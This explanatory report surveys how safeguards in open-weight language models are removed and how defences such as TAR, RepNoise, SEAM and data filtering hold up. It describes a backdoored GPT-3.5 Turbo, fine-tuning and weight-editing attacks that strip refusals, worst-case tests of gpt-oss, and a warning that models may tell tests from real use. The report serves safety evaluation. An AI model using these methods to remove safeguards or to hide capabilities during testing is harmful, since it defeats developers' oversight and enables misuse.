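After training, the provider can test the model again before letting the customer use it. This should catch most accidental losses, since an honest customer has no reason to hide them. Retesting is less dependable against an attacker. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a secret trigger that made the model behave badly when it appeared in a prompt. The model gave severely harmful replies to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger, a rate that would look tolerable in a retest, and to 63.3% of requests with it.

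Finally, the provider has the advantage of running the fine-tuned model on its own servers, where it can apply classifiers and account checks. Kazdan and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 8.6% of their test requests before fine-tuning and to 4.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. They suspected that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly. If so, fine-tuning might have weakened the refusals in the weights, as it did in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a system-level safeguard compensated. A customer would see the same result either way, as long as the provider kept that safeguard running.

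## Training methods meant to survive tampering

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to build all of its protection into the model before release. Some researchers have tried to make that protection last by training the model so that its safeguards resist later tampering, and others by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

Safeguards trained to resist removal have mostly failed when other researchers retested them. Data filtering seems harder to undo, but it protects against only some kinds of misuse, and the main evidence for it comes from the people who built the filter.

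### Simulated attacks during training

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), is a prominent attempt to make a safeguard hard to remove. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and trains it for up to 750 more rounds. In each round, simulated attackers fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps (weight updates). TAR then measures how dangerous the copies have become and adjusts the original weights in the direction that should leave such copies safer.

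Tracing how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further steps may not be feasible, so TAR approximates by calculating a correction for an attacked copy of the model and applying it directly to the original.

The training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

In this formula, attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked model is dangerous. L_retain is high when the model has become worse at ordinary text or its internal activity on that text has drifted. The λ values set how much each term counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

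Suppose, using invented numbers, that one version of a model scores 0.6 for danger after an attack and 0.1 for lost ability, while a second scores 0.2 and 0.9. If danger counts four times as much as lost ability, the totals are 4 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.5 and 4 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.7. Training would favour the second version because its total is lower, although it has lost much more of its ordinary ability.

How the researchers measured danger also mattered. When they trained the model only to do badly at the attacker's task, it did badly for the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and the effect eventually lasted for the whole simulated attack.

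The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Random guessing would average 25% correct. The table compares TAR's biology results with those of two earlier methods, RMU and LLMU.

| Method | Biology questions before attack | Biology questions after attack | Other subjects before attack |
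|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR looks far better than the alternatives when results are averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, but a real attacker would keep the most successful one. TAR also lowers scores in other subjects by about 13 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that it was less reliable against attacks that train a small add-on and against some training speeds that were not in the simulations.

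TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Unlearning, scrambling and self-destruction

RMU and LLMU are unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model. In the table, both lowered the biology score to near the level of guessing, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost score. This suggests that the methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

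The attacked models probably had much of the biology in their weights all along, rather than learning it afresh from the attacker's data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity on dangerous text no longer resembles the original. When they then fine-tuned the model on general encyclopedia text, the defence quickly stopped working, even though the text had nothing to do with biological threats.

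RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful answers towards random noise, which leaves an attacker less structure to build on. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Other defences let the attack proceed but try to make it ruin the model. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that any update that improves its harmful answers also makes its ordinary answers worse. The attacker should then end up with a model that complies with any request but gives useless answers.

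*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by aim. Twelve, including TAR and RepNoise, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and three, including SEAM, try to make it self-destruct. The paper argues that all fifteen have the same weakness. Each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes to the weights or trains for a short time, but a real attacker can exceed those limits once the model is released.

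### Repeating the inventors' own attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested RepNoise and TAR on the inventors' published models. They began with the inventors' code and attack settings. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples, using a different random order in each of five runs per attack.

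At two of the learning rates (which set the size of each training update), the worst of the five runs left the model defended with RepNoise almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A retest of TAR repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the score of the original model without unlearning.

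The inventors' figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the inventors had not misreported anything. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. Small changes to the training software and settings made the attacks even more reliable. The biology score also largely recovered after fine-tuning on text TAR was not supposed to affect, which again suggests the model still had the knowledge.

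Qi and colleagues found that TAR resists tampering partly because the attacker's training becomes unstable. In some attacks, the first few updates were so large that they seemed to wreck the model, and the attack failed. This hinders careless attackers, but steadier training avoids the problem.

Qi and colleagues also found that a test can fail to detect a model's knowledge even before anyone tampers with the model. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the benchmark's standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology material had contaminated their training data, and they released a corrected model without this weakness.

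The corrected model often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Compared with the original model, its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on grade-school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test, but only from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had relied on MMLU to measure general ability, but a model that can no longer write coherent answers may still be able to choose correct ones from a list.

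TAR also weakened safety in other areas. The model answered 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%, perhaps because training it to forget biology had also weakened its ordinary refusals. A developer that used TAR to prevent biological misuse could therefore make its model more likely to help with fraud.

### Longer training

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against prolonged training on harmful examples. They applied each defence to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 examples, or 3,375 training steps.

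All 72 models were more harmful after further training than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness score. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

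"More harmful than at release" includes even small rises, however, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr-7B model below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had already reduced that model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, on tests where guessing earns a substantial score. On Qwen3-8B, the attack on the VAA model raised its harmfulness but cut its ability from 0.455 to 0.255. This is arguably a success for the defence, because the attacker ended up with a poor model.

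More often, the attack did little damage to the model's general ability. When Llama-2-7B-chat was protected by a defence called Vaccine, an attack at the highest learning rate raised its harmfulness score from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general ability improved.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting and used one set of harmful examples, so their results for individual defences are rough. They did not test TAR or RepNoise, so their study adds to the earlier retest but does not repeat it.

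### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both prepare a model for an attacker who fine-tunes it. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Their stronger attack edits the weights directly, without training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama models answered before and after this attack.

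| Model size | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 15% → 68% | 5% → 38% | 4% → 16% |
| 3 billion | 16% → 59% | 3% → 41% | 6% → 22% |
| 8 billion | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |

SEAM gave the 8-billion-parameter model little protection. TAR appears to have done much better, but other results in the paper make this uncertain. In another experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same set of requests, the attack succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. On a different set of requests, the paper gives TAR's result as 33% in one table and 77% in another.

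The counting method also overstates how well a single attempt would work. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers tried 96 variants and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With one variant chosen in advance, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR. An attacker who has the weights can easily try many variants, but would have to check which answers were any good.

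Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to the defence suppressing the harmful knowledge without removing it, the same explanation given for the unlearning results. For this reason, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which also tests attacks that require no training, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

Kuo and colleagues added the new attack to the simulations, which cut its success rate against a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from 93% to 49%. The model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. A defence built this way improves against the attacks its designers thought of, and each addition may make the model less useful.

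### Thousands of steps, or a few hundred

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests that other researchers had run on such defences and concluded that the best methods last for only several hundred training steps.

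Part of this gap comes from the units, because a claim about thousands of examples and a finding of a few hundred steps can describe the same amount of training. A model processes several examples in each step, so 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps at eight examples per step, or about 156 steps at 64.

TAR's claimed resistance was measured in steps, though, so a difference in units does not explain why it fell short. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined described resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but their attacks succeeded within 1,000. A later version, which cites the retest, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

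Most of the remaining gap probably arises because inventors and outside testers choose different attacks. Inventors include the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues also added attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR, which is good practice, but they then improved the method against those attacks. An outside tester, like an attacker, starts from the finished model and looks for whatever still works, so the lower figure is the better guide for predicting misuse.

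Neither figure is a good measure of cost. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that AI models can now help with the engineering, which leaves cost as the main barrier. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $5 to $50 will stop some casual users but not people who are seriously planning one.

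### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove the dangerous material. The first of the filter's two stages quickly searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data.

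A small classifier can then identify which of the remaining documents are about the unwanted subjects, so that harmless biology documents aren't removed just because they share some vocabulary. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers compared two filtered versions with an unfiltered one. The stricter version discarded every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the smaller, higher-quality set used last in training. The milder version filtered the main data the same way but used the classifier on the final set, which removed about 5% of that set.

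All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the hardest version of the biology questions, where the model could not compare possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered the score slightly more than filtering did.

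The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tampered with the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which undid circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

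The difference may be because a model with a suppressed skill needs only a little training to recover it, and almost any training may do, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the attacker's data. The attacker therefore needs good data and enough of it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that assembling this data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, based on the more than $200,000 that the creators of WMDP spent on their datasets and tests. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless substitute. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be.

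TAR's history is a reason for caution about the 10,000-step figure, which also comes from the inventors of the method being tested. They attacked each model four times at a single learning rate. However, they used more steps and more data than any of the earlier studies they compared, so they are less likely to have missed an easy attack. One attack on the models' internal activity noticeably raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. It failed on the harder questions, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models to guess well rather than restoring knowledge.

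The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse an attacker further. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores.

### When the user supplies the missing information

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This limitation matters for any model that can search the web or read a user's files.

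Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods work well together. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract, every combination of defences failed.

The risk of giving a filtered model access to papers depends on what the model adds. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model, so a model that finds an answer in an abstract offers little uplift. A model could help more with a long project, which requires knowing what to look for and noticing when a source is wrong. Human experts are better than novices at searching their own field, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of language models. If so, a filtered model with access to papers would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

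The same property can be useful for a hosted model. A provider could train one filtered model for everyone, connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers, and withdraw that access at any time.

### Larger models and other harms

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the model trained on unfiltered data scored 50% on the standard biology test. The researchers also did not train them to follow instructions. More capable models learn more from each document, so they might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

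The evidence from larger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found that filtering substantially reduced knowledge related to biological risks, and Wallace and colleagues, who found that the filtering applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, was ineffective. Differences between the filters may explain these results, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies they examined that had mentioned filtering had given precise details.

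Filtering also works better against some harms than others. It seems to work for whole areas of science or engineering, where the knowledge is exact and comes from a small share of documents. It has not produced durable protection against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, both of which a model can pick up from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

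Cybersecurity knowledge is likely to be hard to filter for a different reason. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it, so a strict filter would also make the model less useful to defenders and ordinary programmers.

### What each method costs a small model

TAR is a poor choice for small models. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, it lowered scores for following ordinary instructions by 21% in a 1-billion-parameter model, 12% in a 3-billion-parameter model and 9% in an 8-billion-parameter model. Even the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. Small models are less capable to begin with, and people choose them for routine work, where a 21% drop would be obvious. TamperBench also found that TAR greatly reduced ability while providing limited protection.

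SEAM reduces model capabilities less. It left the small models' instruction-following almost unchanged and lowered the large model's MMLU score by five points. But it also protects less, and a simple attack removes the safeguard.

Filtering offers the better balance of benefit to compute, but it takes a larger share of the compute for small models. The compute needed to run the filter depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on both the text and the size of the model. The classifier's 0.83% share for a 6.9-billion-parameter model would become roughly 6% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. However, a company that makes a range of models can filter its data once and use it for all of them, so the small models get the protection with almost no extra compute, much as Terra and Luna got a monitor built for Sol.

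The larger drawback may be lost knowledge. The stricter filter discarded about one document in twelve, including a good deal of harmless biology. That hardly matters for a model that summarises emails, but a company selling models to laboratories would want a more precise filter, which takes more expert work and more computation.

Filtering also has to happen before training. Many small open-weight models are modified versions of another developer's model, and their makers cannot remove a subject the original has already learned. A company that distils a small model from a large one would presumably have to filter the large model's sample answers too, or the small model could learn the excluded material from them.

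For a developer that trains its own small model and publishes the weights, filtering the training data is the most promising way to keep a model that tested below the biology threshold below it. If the data isn't filtered, an attacker may recover abilities that the developer's tests missed because the model refused to answer or had only been trained to hide them. Filtering means the attacker has to teach the model the subject instead.

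Defences such as Booster and CRL may still be useful against accidental loss of safeguards. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers of defences claim only this limited protection when that is all they have shown.

These methods do little to prevent fraud, harassment or other everyday misuse. Writing a fraudulent letter takes the same skills as writing an honest one, so there is no separate body of text to filter out of the training data. For these harms, an open-weight model still relies on its trained refusals.

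## Worst-case capability tests before open release

Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals at little cost, so the case for publishing weights must hold even after the refusals are gone. The usual argument is that if hostile training cannot bring a model up to a capability threshold, losing its safeguards should add little catastrophic risk.

Before release, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, training its own model for dangerous tasks to see how capable a malicious user could make it. OpenAI published the best-known example in August 2025 for its two open-weight gpt-oss models.

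### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could train a finished model much further but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

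They worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger and more capable of the two models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below High in that category and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

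The biology training combined web browsing with expert material, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the results with human baselines.

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused; the trained version beat the experts |
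| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Every model scored higher |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile of PhD experts), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Every model beat the first figure and none beat the second |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (consensus) | Every model scored below both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of PhD experts) | Every model scored lower |

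The gpt-oss models were strong on written knowledge but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the researchers had trained them specifically for that.

OpenAI used its hosted model o3 as the main comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below High in biology. The trained gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one percentage point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other tests in the paper. In the model card, which covers the final release version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on practical knowledge too. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. The trained model averaged about the same as o3 on them and was roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had browsing.

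Because gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, the result shows that it was below the High threshold only if o3 was too, and o3 may have been only slightly below it. OpenAI had put a biology monitor on o3 as a precaution, and it began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, hostile training achieved very little. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level ones, where it scored three points below o3. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so removing refusals did not improve results. Browsing also helped little. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of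 tools and giving up on promising ideas too early.

An attacker can also retry. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. Take an invented p of 20%. If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and 12 attempts give a 93% chance of success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the chance is only 54%. For the professional puzzles, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but perhaps not someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer.

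OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. OpenAI also found that the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The company published the weights on August 5, 2025.

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It declined to rerun every test with software that makes several attempts at each step and picks the best, because it expected little gain.

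### Later open-weight releases

The gpt-oss test was unusual at the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers ran this kind of test. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for weapons risks but did not report its methods or results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model.

Published tests like OpenAI's are hard to find for later releases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers open models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes 88 safety tasks in chat and 311 tasks for agents. These tasks measure how the released models respond to malicious requests and hidden instructions, but not how capable they could become with further training.

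Some developers now endorse such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls capability tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Employees of Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, helped write the framework. It describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its servers, and finally as downloadable weights once safety evaluations were complete. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems, but it does not show that anyone tried to train the model to do harm.

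Government testers have not run worst-case tests either. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it left the model's trained refusals in place, and UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the maximum ability of the open-weight models it tested. Their results are therefore closer to a lower bound on what someone determined to misuse the models could achieve.

### The condition for a safe release

The capability argument amounts to a condition:

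C + e + g < T

C is the capability the developer measures after hostile training, e is the capability its testers failed to elicit, g is the capability that better tools later add, and T is the threshold. The developer observes only C and has to estimate e and g. It also has to decide what score corresponds to T, because the frameworks describe thresholds in words.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sets the threshold at 70 on some scale, and its model scores 58 after hostile training. The developer adds 8 points to allow for anything it missed and for later improvements. The total of 66 is still below the threshold, so the developer publishes the weights.

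| | At release | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| C, measured capability | 58 | 58 |
| e, missed by the testers | 5 | 5 |
| g, gain from better tools | 0 | 9 |
| Actual capability | 63 | 72 |
| T, threshold | 70 | 70 |

A model that really is below the capability threshold on release day can be above it a year later, even if nobody has retrained it and the threshold has not moved. By then the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

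A more thorough test can shrink e. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss. They used small training sets, had no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, and gave the model only basic tools. An attacker might also gain more by restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. To check this, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without cutting back the same biology data. The two did about equally well on biology once neither refused. The filter's weak effect suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the material.

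Small details of a test can also make a model seem less capable than it is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied for formatting answers. A more worrying source of error is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

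No test on release day can measure g, because g depends on tools that don't yet exist. OpenAI's earlier work found that web browsing substantially improves models' biology scores, so a new tool can matter even when the weights stay the same. Lower prices help attackers too. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared costs on tasks that the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved reliably. Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. At those prices, 367 attempts would cost about $4,600 with Claude and $103 with DeepSeek. Harder tasks would cost more, but the price of retrying is unlikely to limit attackers for long.

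Tse and colleagues argue that T should also be lower for open-weight models. A provider can tolerate more capability in a hosted model because monitoring and account bans reduce the risk. An open release also reaches every kind of user at once. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish an altered copy that people with no technical skill can download.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model with them removed. A worst-case test measures only the altered model's capability. For gpt-oss, the gap was large on the written biology questions, where its score rose from about zero to above the experts' once it stopped refusing. In the cybersecurity tests, refusals had not lowered its score.

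No public test measures dangerous help directly, since such a test would have to include correct answers to dangerous questions. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate it by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge close to weapons work.

They applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With safeguards, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or editing the weights directly raised compliance to as much as 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If the attack raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both of these models, the safety gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

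This calculation probably understates how quickly the danger grows with model size. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice test, so the largest model's lead over guessing was about twice the smallest model's (60 points against 30). Fine-tuning also lowered scores on harmless trivia questions, generally by 10 to 30 points, with larger losses in smaller models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no such loss.

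The gap also widened with model size in Qwen 2.5, the only other family Dombrowski and colleagues studied. They caution that their measure may overstate the danger, because a model that answers harmless biology questions correctly could still do worse on dangerous ones.

These results are more reassuring about small models, which are less able to help with harmful requests even when they don't refuse. They also show why a developer can't judge an open release by testing the model with its safeguards on. In those tests, most of the Llama models looked almost equally harmless, from the smallest to the largest.

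### From test scores to practical help

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns whether a novice could create a known threat with a model's help, and a quiz gives only indirect evidence of this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a more direct test of practical help, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

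In OpenAI's tests from the same period, every model scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts on multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge. The trial suggests that such scores can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. It therefore supports the decision to release gpt-oss openly, since even after hostile training that model was only about as capable in biology as a leading model of mid-2025.

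The trial provides weaker support for later releases. A study of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. It also included only novices, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could help a trained biologist.

Developers have had to make decisions without this kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Adding safeguards is a much weaker option for open-weight models.

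### How close open-weight models are now

Most recent government assessments measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Open-weight model | Assessed by | Ability tested | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | Not named | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
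| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months. Its newer estimate is 4 to 7 months.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. In a CAISI test where models build attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 also did poorly at first, scoring 32.2% overall in the joint UK and US tests in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack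 ability, study shows*).

Kimi's next version, K3.1 Pro, was much stronger. It matched Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag behind Mythos 5 was still about four or five months.

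*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had tried to limit this ability by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. The model might have been even stronger without the cut, but it still matched a leading closed model from a few months earlier.

The capability argument looks much weaker for these models than it did for gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied that label partly as a precaution, and matching GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks does not make GLM-5.2 equally capable overall. But a developer of such a model could no longer rely on a comparison with a model below High, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with o3. Developers of smaller and older open-weight models can still make that argument.

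There is less public evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. It did not measure whether the answers were correct. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Zhang, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the general lag of open-weight models at six months to a year. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, so a rough guess is that open-weight models of similar ability would have appeared between January and July 2026. A worst-case test of a current model could check this guess.

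### Comparing a release with models already available

OpenAI's other reason for releasing gpt-oss was that the model added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the version of gpt-oss given hostile training. Those existing models were tested without hostile training or a browsing tool, so their scores probably understate their worst-case capabilities. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies everyone its benefits.

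But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 58 on the invented scale used earlier, and each new release scores two points more than the last. After six releases, the best model scores 70 and reaches the threshold, although no developer added more than two points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own paper, and Tse and colleagues also point out that small increases compound.

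OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the trained gpt-oss generally did better. During testing, two stronger open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The added risk of gpt-oss looked smaller because competitors had already released these models, and the comparison did not require them to have passed a worst-case test.

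A new model that only matches existing models' scores can also put the same ability within reach of more people if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, for example, to fit on a single high-end graphics processor. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison left out such factors.

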